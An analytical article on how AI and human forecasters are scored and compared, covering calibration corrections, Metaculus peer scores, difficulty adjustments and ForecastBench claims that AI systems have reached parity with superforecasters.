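As with full recalibration, the situation forecaster moves from second place to first, and only its calibration improves. Any positive value of a preserves the order of the forecasts: equal forecasts remain equal, and a higher one remains higher. (If a scorer uses fixed bins, some forecasts may cross into another bin and change the measured resolution slightly.)

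The adjustment makes the other two forecasters worse because they were already calibrated. It can harm an overconfident forecaster more. Applying a coefficient of √3 to the average forecast in each of Nel's bins would roughly double Opus 4.5's reliability term, from 0.020 to 0.039. Its Brier score would rise to about 0.247, worse than always forecasting the base rate. Developers need to know whether a system is overconfident or underconfident before choosing a coefficient.

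Fitting the coefficient to past questions doesn't guarantee the best value for new ones. On 498 ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.1140 without correction and 0.1076 with a coefficient of √3. When they instead fitted the coefficient to a different set of questions, released by Halawi and colleagues, the score was 0.1104, which is about half the improvement.

### Did the human forecasts get the same correction?

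The correction matters for the claim that the system has caught up with the best human forecasters. On the same 498 questions, the superforecasters' medians scored 0.1110. The AI system scored 0.1125 after a supervising model had searched for more news to settle disagreements among the ten runs, and 0.1076 after Platt scaling. That improvement of 0.0049 moved the system from slightly behind the superforecasters to 0.0034 ahead.

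In their main results, Alur and colleagues compare the scaled AI forecasts with unscaled human ones. They acknowledge that a fair comparison arguably requires scaling both, and they do so in a further analysis. The best coefficient was 1.72 (almost exactly √3) for the superforecasters and 2.27 for the AI system. With √3, the AI system still scored better than the superforecasters did with their own best coefficient.

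That answers the objection about unequal treatment on these questions, although the main table doesn't show it. Alur and colleagues still call the system and the superforecasters statistically indistinguishable, with a p-value of 0.15 for the unscaled human forecasts. They also don't publish Murphy terms for either, so the system could have matched the superforecasters' total score with less resolution and better calibration, or the reverse.

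### What search and training add

Scores from each stage of the AIA system partly show where its gains came from. An average of ten runs scored 0.1230 without search and 0.1140 with it. The supervising model and Platt scaling then lowered the score to 0.1076. Scaling accounted for about a third of the total improvement, and that third came from reliability, since scaling can't increase resolution. The rest came from search and the supervising model. News should help a forecaster tell cases apart, but it may also help the forecaster avoid overconfident guesses, and the total scores don't show how much each effect contributed.

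Search made a far larger difference in a small live test in August 2025. On 64 prediction-market questions that closed within days, Alur and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. Uncertainty can't exceed 0.25, so without search the calibration error must have been at least 0.11 larger than the resolution. With search, the calibration error was at most 0.100, because it can't exceed the Brier score. Search must therefore have improved calibration in this test, whatever its effect on resolution. If the system still scaled its forecasts when it had no search results, the scaling would have made its errors worse.

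Resolution gained from search also needs checking for leaks. When researchers test a system on past events, a search tool may return a page updated after the event, and the model can then read the answer. Such a leak looks like excellent insight into individual cases. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their system's search results revealed later information. In a deliberately harsh check, they set the forecasts to 50% on questions with several suspicious results, which worsened the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

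OpenAI's openly available OSS-120b was much more affected. It appeared to beat every other model on a set of questions from heavily traded prediction markets, with a score of 0.1076, but Alur and colleagues then found that 17% of its news searches had leaked information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions. Murphy's decomposition couldn't have detected the leaks, because a forecaster's resolution doesn't depend on how it obtained its information.

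Developers have also trained models directly on the outcomes of past questions. Benjamin Turtel and colleagues (2025) did this with Polymarket questions, and Li and colleagues cite their work as having narrowed the gap to superforecasters without closing it. Such training could teach a model to state better-calibrated probabilities, to recognise which events are more likely, or both. Either improvement could narrow the gap in total accuracy, so a smaller gap doesn't show whether the trained model understands events better.

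## How do peer scores compare a forecaster with the crowd?

Metaculus tournaments rank forecasters, both people and AI systems, by comparing them with everyone else who answered the same questions. When all forecasters answer every question, this ranks them in the same order as the plain log score, so a good result is not better evidence of insight, even though the crowd is much harder to beat than a fixed forecast of 50%. The comparison is more useful when forecasters choose different questions, although the result then depends on who else answered.

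### The two formulas

Metaculus builds both of its main scores from the log score. Write p for the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. For a yes/no question,

Baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2

For yes/no questions, the baseline score is the log score on a more readable scale, where a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't.

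The peer score replaces the fixed 50% with the other forecasters on the question. If there are N of them, and the i-th gave probability pᵢ to the actual outcome,

Peer score = 100 × (1/N) Σ (ln p − ln pᵢ)

A forecaster's peer score on a question equals 100 × (ln p − ln G), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred and G is the geometric mean of the probabilities the other forecasters gave to it. A positive score means the forecaster's log score was higher than the others' average. The peer scores on a question always sum to zero, because any lead one forecaster has over another counts equally against the other.

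Suppose the three forecasters in the running example are the only ones being compared. The category forecaster's average log score is 0.033 better than the situation forecaster's and 0.102 better than the constant forecaster's. Its mean peer score is the average of these two differences multiplied by 100, which is +6.7.

| Forecaster | Log score | Baseline score | Peer score | Peer score, kind A | Peer score, kind B |
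|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.611 | +11.9 | −8.5 | −13.8 | −3.3 |
| Category | −0.509 | +26.6 | +6.7 | −0.7 | +14.2 |
| Situation | −0.542 | +21.8 | +1.8 | +14.5 | −10.9 |

The situation forecaster wins by a wide margin on the negotiations but loses by almost as much on the heads of government. The category forecaster again comes first overall.

### Why subtracting the crowd's score leaves the order unchanged

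Let S be a forecaster's average score over a set of questions, and R the average score of a reference forecast, such as a market price, over the same questions. The forecaster's average advantage over the reference is S − R. If all forecasters answer the same questions, R is the same for all of them, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking. This holds for both the Brier score and the log score, even if the reference forecast varies between questions.

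For example, suppose a market had priced the promising negotiations at 0.80, the unpromising ones at 0.20 and the B questions at 0.10. Its Brier score would be 0.125. The category forecaster would score 0.045 worse than the market, the situation forecaster 0.051 worse and the constant forecaster 0.085 worse, so their order would not change. A fourth forecaster that copied the market's prices would match its score and rank first.

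The peer score is a slightly different case because each forecaster is compared with the others and not with itself, so no two have quite the same reference. Let n be the total number of forecasters and M the average log score of all n. The others' average is then (nM − S)/(n − 1), which gives

Peer score = 100 × [S − (nM − S)/(n − 1)] = 100 × n/(n − 1) × (S − M)

M and the factor n/(n − 1) are the same for everyone, so peer scores again rank forecasters in the same order as log scores. With three forecasters the factor is 1.5, and with a hundred it is about 1.01. The factor changes if the number of forecasters varies from question to question, but this hardly matters when there are many of them.

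A peer score therefore can't separate insight from base-rate knowledge any better than the log score it is based on. A negative peer score doesn't rule out insight either. If all the other forecasters were category forecasters, the situation forecaster would average −3.3, even though only it could tell the negotiations apart.

Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, checked the result on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, with about 371,000 forecasts on market questions. In every round, ranking the models by their advantage over the market price produced the same order as ranking them by Brier score. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and its authors develop forecasting systems. But this result follows from the algebra above, so the data could only confirm that the calculation was right.

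In the preprint's July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 model configurations. Fourteen of the top 15 configurations had received the market price in their prompts, including the top one, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A leaderboard of "advantage over the market" would have put the models that stayed closest to the market at the top. Testing whether a forecast adds anything to the price requires a different measure, incremental information.

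### When forecasters choose their own questions

The proof requires everyone to answer the same questions, but most Metaculus users answer only some of them. Suppose the situation forecaster answers only the questions about negotiations, the category forecaster answers only those about heads of government, and the constant forecaster answers everything. The category forecaster then has a much better Brier score (0.09) than the situation forecaster (0.20), mainly because its questions were easier. The peer score compares each of them with the constant forecaster on the questions they share, and the situation forecaster scores higher, at +18.8 against +11.6.

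Metaculus says it designed the peer score partly to compensate for differences in difficulty when people with limited time choose different questions. It previously compared forecasters with the community forecast, a median of all users' forecasts weighted towards recent ones. Most people did worse than the community forecast, and many found this demoralising. Peer scores, by contrast, are calculated so that they average zero.

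However, how well peer scores correct for difficulty depends on how good the other forecasters are. With the same forecasts on the negotiations, the situation forecaster scores +18.8 against the constant forecaster, +10.1 against the category forecaster, and −9.2 against an opponent that correctly forecasts 0.80 and 0.20. Peer scores can therefore fairly compare two people who choose different questions only if their opponents were about equally good. A statistical difficulty adjustment is meant to address this problem.

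The field also matters when interpreting ranks. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's review of its own analyses, describes how a simple bot using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and AI systems. The bot ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against just the 54 people who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which put it below the middle. Most of the people it beat had skipped many of the questions.

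A forecaster's rank also depends on how a site combines peer scores. When Metaculus tried ranking users by their average peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. With a minimum of 30 questions, the winners had all answered between 30 and 40. For its peer accuracy medals, Metaculus now adds imaginary questions with a score of zero until everyone has at least 40. Tournaments add up the peer scores, and a skipped question counts as zero.

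Skipping a question gives a peer score of zero, so a forecaster can raise its total by skipping questions on which it would score below zero. If the situation forecaster skips the heads of government, its total rises from 177 to 724 points. It overtakes the category forecaster, whose total falls from 675 to 546 because it loses a weak opponent on those questions. To skip them deliberately, though, the situation forecaster would need to know that its forecasts on them were poor. Calculated from its own probabilities, a forecaster's expected peer score is never negative, because under a proper score no other forecast has a higher expected score than its own.

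### How much is frequent updating worth?

Forecasters on the main Metaculus site can change their forecasts while a question is open. Metaculus calculates the score at every moment and averages it over the whole period from opening to scheduled close. A forecast stands until its author changes it, and the score is zero before the first forecast. In the site's example, a question is open for five days and resolves yes. A user makes no forecast on day 1, forecasts 40% on day 2 and 70% on day 3, leaves the forecast unchanged on day 4 and raises it to 80% on day 5. The daily baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. The user's coverage, the share of the question's lifetime with a forecast standing, is 80%.

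If a question resolves early, the remaining time also counts as zero. Without this rule, forecasters could raise their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. Metaculus gives the example of someone with a 20% chance of being fired at a review this week and, if they keep the job, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecasts are 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If only the time before resolution counted, these would have an expected baseline score of +36, while forecasting 99% this week and 5% afterwards would have +68. With the zeros included, the honest forecasts have the higher expected score, +56 compared with +48.

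Metaculus averages scores over time because it wants to publish up-to-date forecasts. It acknowledges that forecasters who forget to update may score poorly for reasons unrelated to their judgement.

This effect can be large. Suppose a question is open for 100 days, and early news raises the probability of yes from 50% to 90%. One forecaster updates at once and the others do so 40 days later. During those 40 days, the faster forecaster has an expected advantage of

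100 × [0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5)] = 36.8 points

Averaged over the question's lifetime, this is worth 14.7 points, even if all the forecasters agree about what the news means.

Some forecasts need updating even when there is no news. Suppose a head of government has a 30% chance of losing office within 90 days, and the risk is the same every day. If the leader is still in office after 60 days, the chance of losing office in the remaining 30 is 1 − 0.7^(1/3), or about 11%. At that point, a forecaster that applies this formula has an expected lead of 10 points over one that left its forecast at 30%. A program could apply the formula every hour without knowing which country the question was about.

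### Copying the community forecast

A forecaster can also earn a good peer score by repeating the community forecast. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the community forecast has an average peer score of 14.8 and has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. The score is positive because combining forecasts cancels out some individual errors, so the median usually beats the average forecaster.

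The same thing happens in the running example. The median of the three forecasts is 0.50 for the promising negotiations, 0.40 for the unpromising ones and 0.30 for the heads of government. A fourth entrant could copy this median on every question without knowing anything about the questions, and it would come second with a mean peer score of +1.21, just ahead of the situation forecaster's +1.17 in the enlarged field.

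A proper score doesn't discourage copying, because someone with no better information may honestly believe the crowd's forecast. Metaculus discourages it by hiding the community forecast when a question opens, by default for two or three days. In some tournaments, forecasts made during this hidden period have counted for half or all of a forecaster's coverage. Metaculus also calculates "spot" scores, which use only the forecast standing at a single moment, usually when the community forecast becomes visible.

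With ordinary time-averaging, hiding the community forecast for a short period gives only weak protection against copying. On a question open for 90 days, a forecaster who starts copying after three days can still copy for 97% of the time. Forecasters can also see prices on Polymarket or Kalshi if either has a market on the same event.

Tuning a model to forecast like the crowd is less useful than showing it the crowd's current forecast. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus optimised a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to the community's. The new prompt did produce closer forecasts than the old one, but in a live tournament in autumn 2025 it averaged +2.76 points per question, compared with +4.71 for the old prompt.

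### The Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup

An AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants had made forecasts over about four months, on subjects including the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and it beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

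Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites the Cup as a sign that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one tournament, and the Hindustan Times points out that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written shortly before the Cup ended, compares such results to exhibition matches, although its author works with Preseen, which builds AI forecasters and came third in the spring Cup.

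The Cup also rewarded updating. According to the Hindustan Times, the forecasters who were "closest for longest" won the most points. An AI system can check its sources day and night. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Few people would do that for dozens of questions over four months. The final standings don't show how many points came from such monitoring and how many from better initial forecasts.

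### Bots against professional forecasters

FutureEval, Metaculus's series of tests for AI forecasters, removes most of the advantage of updating. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus gave the bots 90 minutes to answer each question and scored only the forecast in place when the question closed. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), whom Metaculus selects for their records on the site, answered a random third of the questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

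To compare the two groups, Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten best bots. It chooses those bots by their results on other questions, so that it doesn't pick ones that were merely lucky on the questions used for the comparison. For yes/no questions, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pro team's. A negative average means the Pros did better.

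| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which reports a p-value of 0.935. That p-value implies the approximate interval in the table. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. The gap has almost disappeared, but the summer interval is wide enough that either side could be ahead by several points.

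Individual Pros still did better than most individual bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer. The average also combines question types with different results. Metaculus found that in the spring the bot team was behind by 2.5 points on yes/no questions and ahead by 3.5 on numerical ones, though both samples were small. The Pros had the better score on 64% of all questions, but the bots often won by larger margins.

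These near-ties involve specialised systems, most of which combine several models and many searches. Metaculus also runs standard models with one fixed prompt, and the best of these was still about 16 peer points behind the Pros in May 2026, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*.

FutureEval suggests that updating doesn't explain all of the AI systems' success in the Cup. If the best bots can nearly match a team of Pros with a single forecast per question, they could plausibly beat most Cup entrants without updating more often. According to the Hindustan Times, Liang's bot was also leading an AI-only Metaculus tournament in September. This was probably the FutureEval contest, in which case the bot's lead didn't come from updating.

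But subtracting one result from the other wouldn't show how much updating contributed to the Cup result, because the questions, opponents and systems were different. Metaculus could measure that contribution by rescoring the Cup at a single moment. It has already considered two such leaderboards, one using forecasts from the end of the hidden period and the other using forecasts in place a tenth of the way through each question's lifetime. If the AI systems kept their places, faster updating could not be the main reason for their success. Even then, their lead over the other entrants could come from better base rates, better calibration or more insight into individual cases, since all three raise a peer score.

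## How can forecasters who answered different questions be compared?

Suppose the constant forecaster answers only the fifty questions about heads of government. A tenth of them resolve yes, so its Brier score is 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.130. The category forecaster answers all hundred questions and scores 0.170. A leaderboard of raw scores would put the constant forecaster first, although it has less information. On the fifty questions that both answered, the category forecaster scores 0.090, which is 0.040 better than the constant forecaster.

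Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their Brier scores by picking easier ones. For this reason, *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which looked for signs of skill in forecasters' written explanations, avoided comparing raw scores. AI systems have a different problem, because a model released this year can't make a genuine forecast on a question that closed last year. It therefore has to answer different questions from its predecessors.

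In the main comparison of language models in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), the question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores and the model for only 0.5%. The remaining 14% or so came from everything else, such as a model doing unusually well on one question. If these shares hold generally, two models answering separate random samples would need about 200 questions each for the effect of chance to be as small as a typical difference in skill. They would need only about 30 if they answered the same questions.

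### Subtracting a reference score

The safest way to compare two forecasters is to use only the questions that both answered. If they have none in common, a third forecaster who answered all the questions can serve as a reference. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses the median of the 11 preceding forecasts by other people as the reference, and subtracts its Brier score from that of each person's forecast. Using a reference from the same time also adjusts for many questions getting easier as their deadlines approach.

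A market price can do the same job. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula for the difficulty-adjusted Brier score that ForecastBench uses:

Adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For a question taken from a prediction market, the difficulty is the market's Brier score. The adjustment subtracts this difficulty from a forecaster's score, which removes most of the forecaster's error on questions the market got badly wrong. Adding back the average difficulty puts the result on the usual Brier scale.

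Suppose again that the situation forecaster answers only the negotiations, the category forecaster answers only the questions about heads of government, and the constant forecaster answers everything. A market with prices of 0.80, 0.20 and 0.10 for the three groups of questions would score 0.16 on the negotiations and 0.09 on the heads of government, for an average of 0.125. The situation forecaster's adjusted score is 0.20 − 0.16 + 0.125 = 0.165, and the category forecaster's is 0.09 − 0.09 + 0.125 = 0.125.

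The adjustment puts the category forecaster well ahead, but if both had answered all hundred questions, they would have nearly tied, with scores of 0.170 and 0.176. The category forecaster matched the market on the questions about heads of government, and the adjustment assumes that it would also have done so on the questions about negotiations. It would actually have scored 0.09 worse than the market on those.

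### Two-way fixed effects

Many questions have no market price. A two-way fixed-effects model estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' own scores, by assuming that each score is a sum of three parts:

Score of forecaster f on question q = forecaster effect + question effect + error

Each forecaster's effect is the same on every question, and each question's effect is the same for every forecaster. Least squares then finds the effects that minimize the sum of squared errors. Only differences between forecasters matter, so one forecaster's effect can be set to zero.

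If the constant forecaster in the example has an effect of zero, its scores of 0.29 on the negotiations and 0.13 on the heads of government are the average question effects for the two kinds. The situation forecaster scored 0.20 on the negotiations, so its effect is 0.20 − 0.29 = −0.09. The category forecaster scored 0.09 on the heads of government, so its effect is 0.09 − 0.13 = −0.04. Adding these effects to the constant forecaster's overall score of 0.210 gives estimates of the other two forecasters' scores on the full set of questions.

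| Forecaster | Questions answered | Raw score | Adjusted by market | Adjusted by fixed effects | Score if it had answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Category | Heads of government | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Situation | Negotiations | 0.200 | 0.165 | 0.120 | 0.176 |

The fixed-effects estimate is exactly right for the category forecaster, which beats the constant forecaster by 0.04 on both kinds of question. It is far too favorable for the situation forecaster, which beats the constant forecaster by 0.09 on negotiations but would have done worse than it on the heads of government. More data from the other two forecasters wouldn't help, because it wouldn't show how the situation forecaster would have done on the questions it didn't answer.

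So the two adjustments rank the forecasters differently, and both get the size of the gap wrong. Each assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the reference is the same on the questions it skipped as on those it answered. This is more plausible if the questions it answered are a random sample than if they are all of one kind.

Using both adjustments doesn't help. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* proves that subtracting the market's score before fitting a fixed-effects model leaves every forecaster effect unchanged. The market's score is the same for everyone who answered a question, so the question effect absorbs it. In the example, the market-adjusted scores on the negotiations are 0.13 for the constant forecaster and 0.04 for the situation forecaster, so the difference is still −0.09.

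Fixed effects also require forecasters to be connected by shared questions, either directly or through other forecasters. Without the constant forecaster, the situation forecaster and the category forecaster would have no such connection and could not be ranked. The connecting forecasters must also stay equally good over time. Suppose a language model answers questions in 2024 and again in 2026, when its knowledge is out of date and its Brier score on equally hard questions is 0.02 worse. If it were the only connection between the two years, the fixed-effects model would overestimate the difficulty of the 2026 questions by 0.02, and every forecaster that started in 2026 would look 0.02 better than it was.

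### Weighting questions instead of adjusting for them

Adjusting for difficulty adds or subtracts a number for each question. Weighting multiplies the score, so that some questions count more than others. Leaderboards often adjust for difficulty without choosing weights deliberately, even though a plain average of Brier scores gives some questions much more influence than others.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate of the other questions. Its Brier score is the average of 0 and 0.25, or 0.125. A second forecaster knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves its score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. Its average is about 0.10, so it ranks higher, although predicting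 every rare event would be more impressive.

A scorer could correct the imbalance by dividing each score by b(1 − b), where b is the question's base rate. The forecaster that foresees the rare events would then score (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and the other (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, which reverses the ranking. But the weighting also adds noise. If a forecaster gives 5% to a rare event that then happens, its weighted score on that one question would be 19, as much as the total for 19 even questions answered with 50%.

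Item response models estimate such weights from the data. Psychologists developed them to compare students who had taken different tests. In a common version, the probability that a student with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here d is the question's difficulty, and a, its slope, measures how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. (Psychologists call a the question's "discrimination", which is different from a forecaster's discrimination.) Take two questions with a difficulty of 0. With a slope of 2, a student of ability 1 has an 88% chance of answering correctly and one of ability −1 has a 12% chance. With a slope of 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%. A correct answer to the question with the steeper slope is much better evidence of ability, and the model's estimate of ability depends on the sum of the slopes of the questions answered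 correctly.

For probability forecasts, the model can use scores instead of right and wrong answers. In a simple version, a forecaster's Brier score on a question is d − aθ plus an error. If every question has the same slope a, this is the fixed-effects model. If the slopes differ, the estimate of θ gives more weight to questions on which good forecasters clearly beat poor ones, and almost none to a question that everyone gets right.

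Prophet Arena, a benchmark Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses an item response model in this way. According to *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, it gives less weight to questions that separate forecasters poorly and that the market has already priced in. The preprint adds that a question can separate good models from bad ones even if the market price already reflects all the information in the good models' forecasts.

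Item response models usually give each forecaster a single ability, which wouldn't fit the running example. On the negotiations, the order from best to worst is situation, category, constant. On the heads of government, it is category, constant, situation. A single ability per forecaster can't produce both orders, because the two orders would be the same if both kinds of question had positive slopes and exactly reversed if one kind had a negative slope.

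### Which corrections keep a score proper?

Subtracting a number that the forecaster can't influence doesn't change which forecast has the best expected score, so the market adjustment keeps the Brier score proper. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* makes the same point. In a fixed-effects model, the forecaster's own score affects the estimate of a question's difficulty. But if the difficulty is the average of everyone's scores on the question, this only shrinks the forecaster's adjusted score toward zero by a constant factor, as with peer scores.

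Multiplying by a weight is also harmless if the weight is positive and doesn't depend on the forecaster's own report or the outcome. A weight based on the market price on the day the question opened meets these conditions, but one calculated after the question resolves may not.

A common way of standardising scores fails for this reason. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* subtracts the average Brier score on each question and divides by the standard deviation. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), which reports on a forecasting competition, does this separately for each day a question was open. Subtracting the average adjusts for difficulty, but dividing by the standard deviation weights each question by an amount that depends on the outcome.

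Suppose half of a large crowd gives an event a 10% chance and the other half gives it 30%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.01 and 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Dividing by these numbers gives an error four times as much weight when the event fails to happen. A forecaster that believes the chance is 20% then minimises its expected score by reporting

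f = (0.2/0.16) / (0.2/0.16 + 0.8/0.04) = 0.059

Reporting the crowd's average would be honest, but reporting 6% has a better expected score. Even if nobody tries to exploit this, the ranking will favour people who exaggerate in the crowd's direction. An item response model can have the same fault, because one can't estimate the slope of a one-off question until its outcome is known.

### How ForecastBench adjusts its scores

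ForecastBench began with raw Brier scores, which worked while every forecaster answered the same questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) explains why raw scores stopped working. The Forecasting Research Institute issues 500 new questions every two weeks, models join and leave the benchmark, and the superforecasters had answered only one round, in July 2024.

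Half of the questions in each round are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The other half are dataset questions, like the one about protests in Niger, which software generates from public data. Dataset questions have no market price, so they need their own adjustment.

The institute therefore uses two adjustments. On its tournament leaderboard, which allows search tools, fine-tuning and combinations of models, it measures the difficulty of a market question by the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. It estimates the difficulty of dataset questions with a two-way fixed-effects model. Its baseline leaderboard, for models without tools, uses fixed effects for both types. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, the institute does this because models without tools can't look up current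 information, so a live market price is too demanding a reference for them.

The two adjustments also behave differently over time. Dominus compared the difficulty estimates published on five consecutive days in August 2026. None of the 2,987 estimates for market questions changed on the tournament leaderboard, because a market's Brier score is fixed once the question resolves. All 2,987 changed on the baseline leaderboard, because a fixed-effects estimate depends on every other score in the data. A forecaster's adjusted score can therefore change when other forecasters' questions resolve. To keep the difficulty estimates reliable, the institute excludes models from the calculation once they are more than a year past the end of their training data.

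The final score is a simple average of a forecaster's results on market questions and dataset questions. The superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions therefore count as much as their 521 resolved dataset questions, so each market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset question. Under the original rules, as Karger and colleagues described them, unresolved market questions were scored against the crowd's current forecast, so early results partly measured agreement with the crowd.

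The institute tested its method in simulations, where the researchers set each forecaster's true skill. According to Dominus, who cites the institute's methodology report, rankings by the difficulty-adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.81 for peer scores, 0.78 for a version of the Brier skill score and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. Peer scores probably did worse than the difficulty-adjusted score because they don't adjust for the quality of the other forecasters on each question.

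These figures are good evidence that raw scores are a poor way to rank forecasters who answered different questions. They are weaker evidence about how well the method works on real forecasters, because a simulation contains only the complications its designers put in. The institute did include cases in which the questions hard for the market differ from those hard for forecasters.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a benchmark that could avoid most of the problem. It poses questions as of a past date and gives the AI system an archive to search, so a model released later can answer the same questions as an earlier one. However, the later model may have seen the answers in training. ForecastBench avoids that risk by asking only about the future, so it needs an adjustment to compare models that answered different questions.

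### The claim of parity with superforecasters

In October 2025, the superforecasters still led ForecastBench with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues projected from past progress that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They noted that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had answered no questions in common, so their relative positions were "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". In March 2026, with the gap at 0.017, Kučinskas and colleagues moved the projected date to 2027.

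The announcement came much sooner, in July 2026, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top AI entry, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

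A p-value of 0.41 means that chance alone would often produce a difference as large as the one observed. It doesn't show that the two are equally accurate, because a test with little data could give the same result even if one were clearly better. Figures that Dominus calculated for the market questions in August give an idea of how imprecise the comparison is. Relative to the market price, Cassi's adjusted Brier score was −0.0220 (95% interval −0.040 to −0.006) and the superforecasters' was −0.0173 (−0.035 to −0.002), where lower is better. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.024, roughly five times Cassi's lead of 0.005.

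The institute made several of these reservations itself. It wrote that many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, that the results were "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance", and that they could change as more questions resolved. It also acknowledged that, because it had last surveyed superforecasters in 2024, its comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation that grew less reliable with time. The institute's analysis supported only the "equal" in Astral Codex Ten's November 2026 claim that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on ForecastBench.

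According to the same announcement, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and lists entries once at least 225 of those questions have resolved. The institute considers these early results robust. However, four Google DeepMind models had ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March of the same year, and only one still did in mid-April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

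### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, so it would lose business if customers believed AI was just as good. It also knows more than most about how superforecasters work. Its *Not So Fast*, published about a week after the parity claim, mainly objected that the institute had compared constantly improving AI systems with a "frozen" human baseline. This is true, and the institute had said much the same. If superforecasters have improved since 2024, perhaps by using AI themselves, the comparison would not show it.

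Good Judgment also argues that the 2024 round didn't show superforecasters at their best. They had many questions to answer in little time and mostly worked alone, although research on forecasting tournaments has found that teams do better. Good Judgment says about eight people answered each question on average, while even its most basic commissions usually involve 16 or more, who can discuss the question and update their forecasts. The AI systems on ForecastBench also forecast each market question only once per round, so neither side updated its forecasts. But the AI systems weren't limited to working alone, because a developer can have several models check each other's work.

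A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the opposite objection. The comparison was between one language model and the median of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than the group's individual members. The reader suggested comparing one model with one person, or a group of models with a group of people. This objection is weaker against the July claim, because Cassi's system already combines several models. Together, the two objections show that "superforecaster-level" means the level of a particular median, from a small group that worked under particular conditions.

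In the same article, Good Judgment cited an outdated statement from Metaculus that its professional forecasters had beaten AI systems "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. The professionals' lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026, and Wilson found no significant difference in the summer either. These contests are better evidence here than ForecastBench because both sides answered the same questions in the same season, so the comparison needs no adjustment for difficulty. Their results agree with the institute's claim of rough parity, although the people, questions and AI systems were different.

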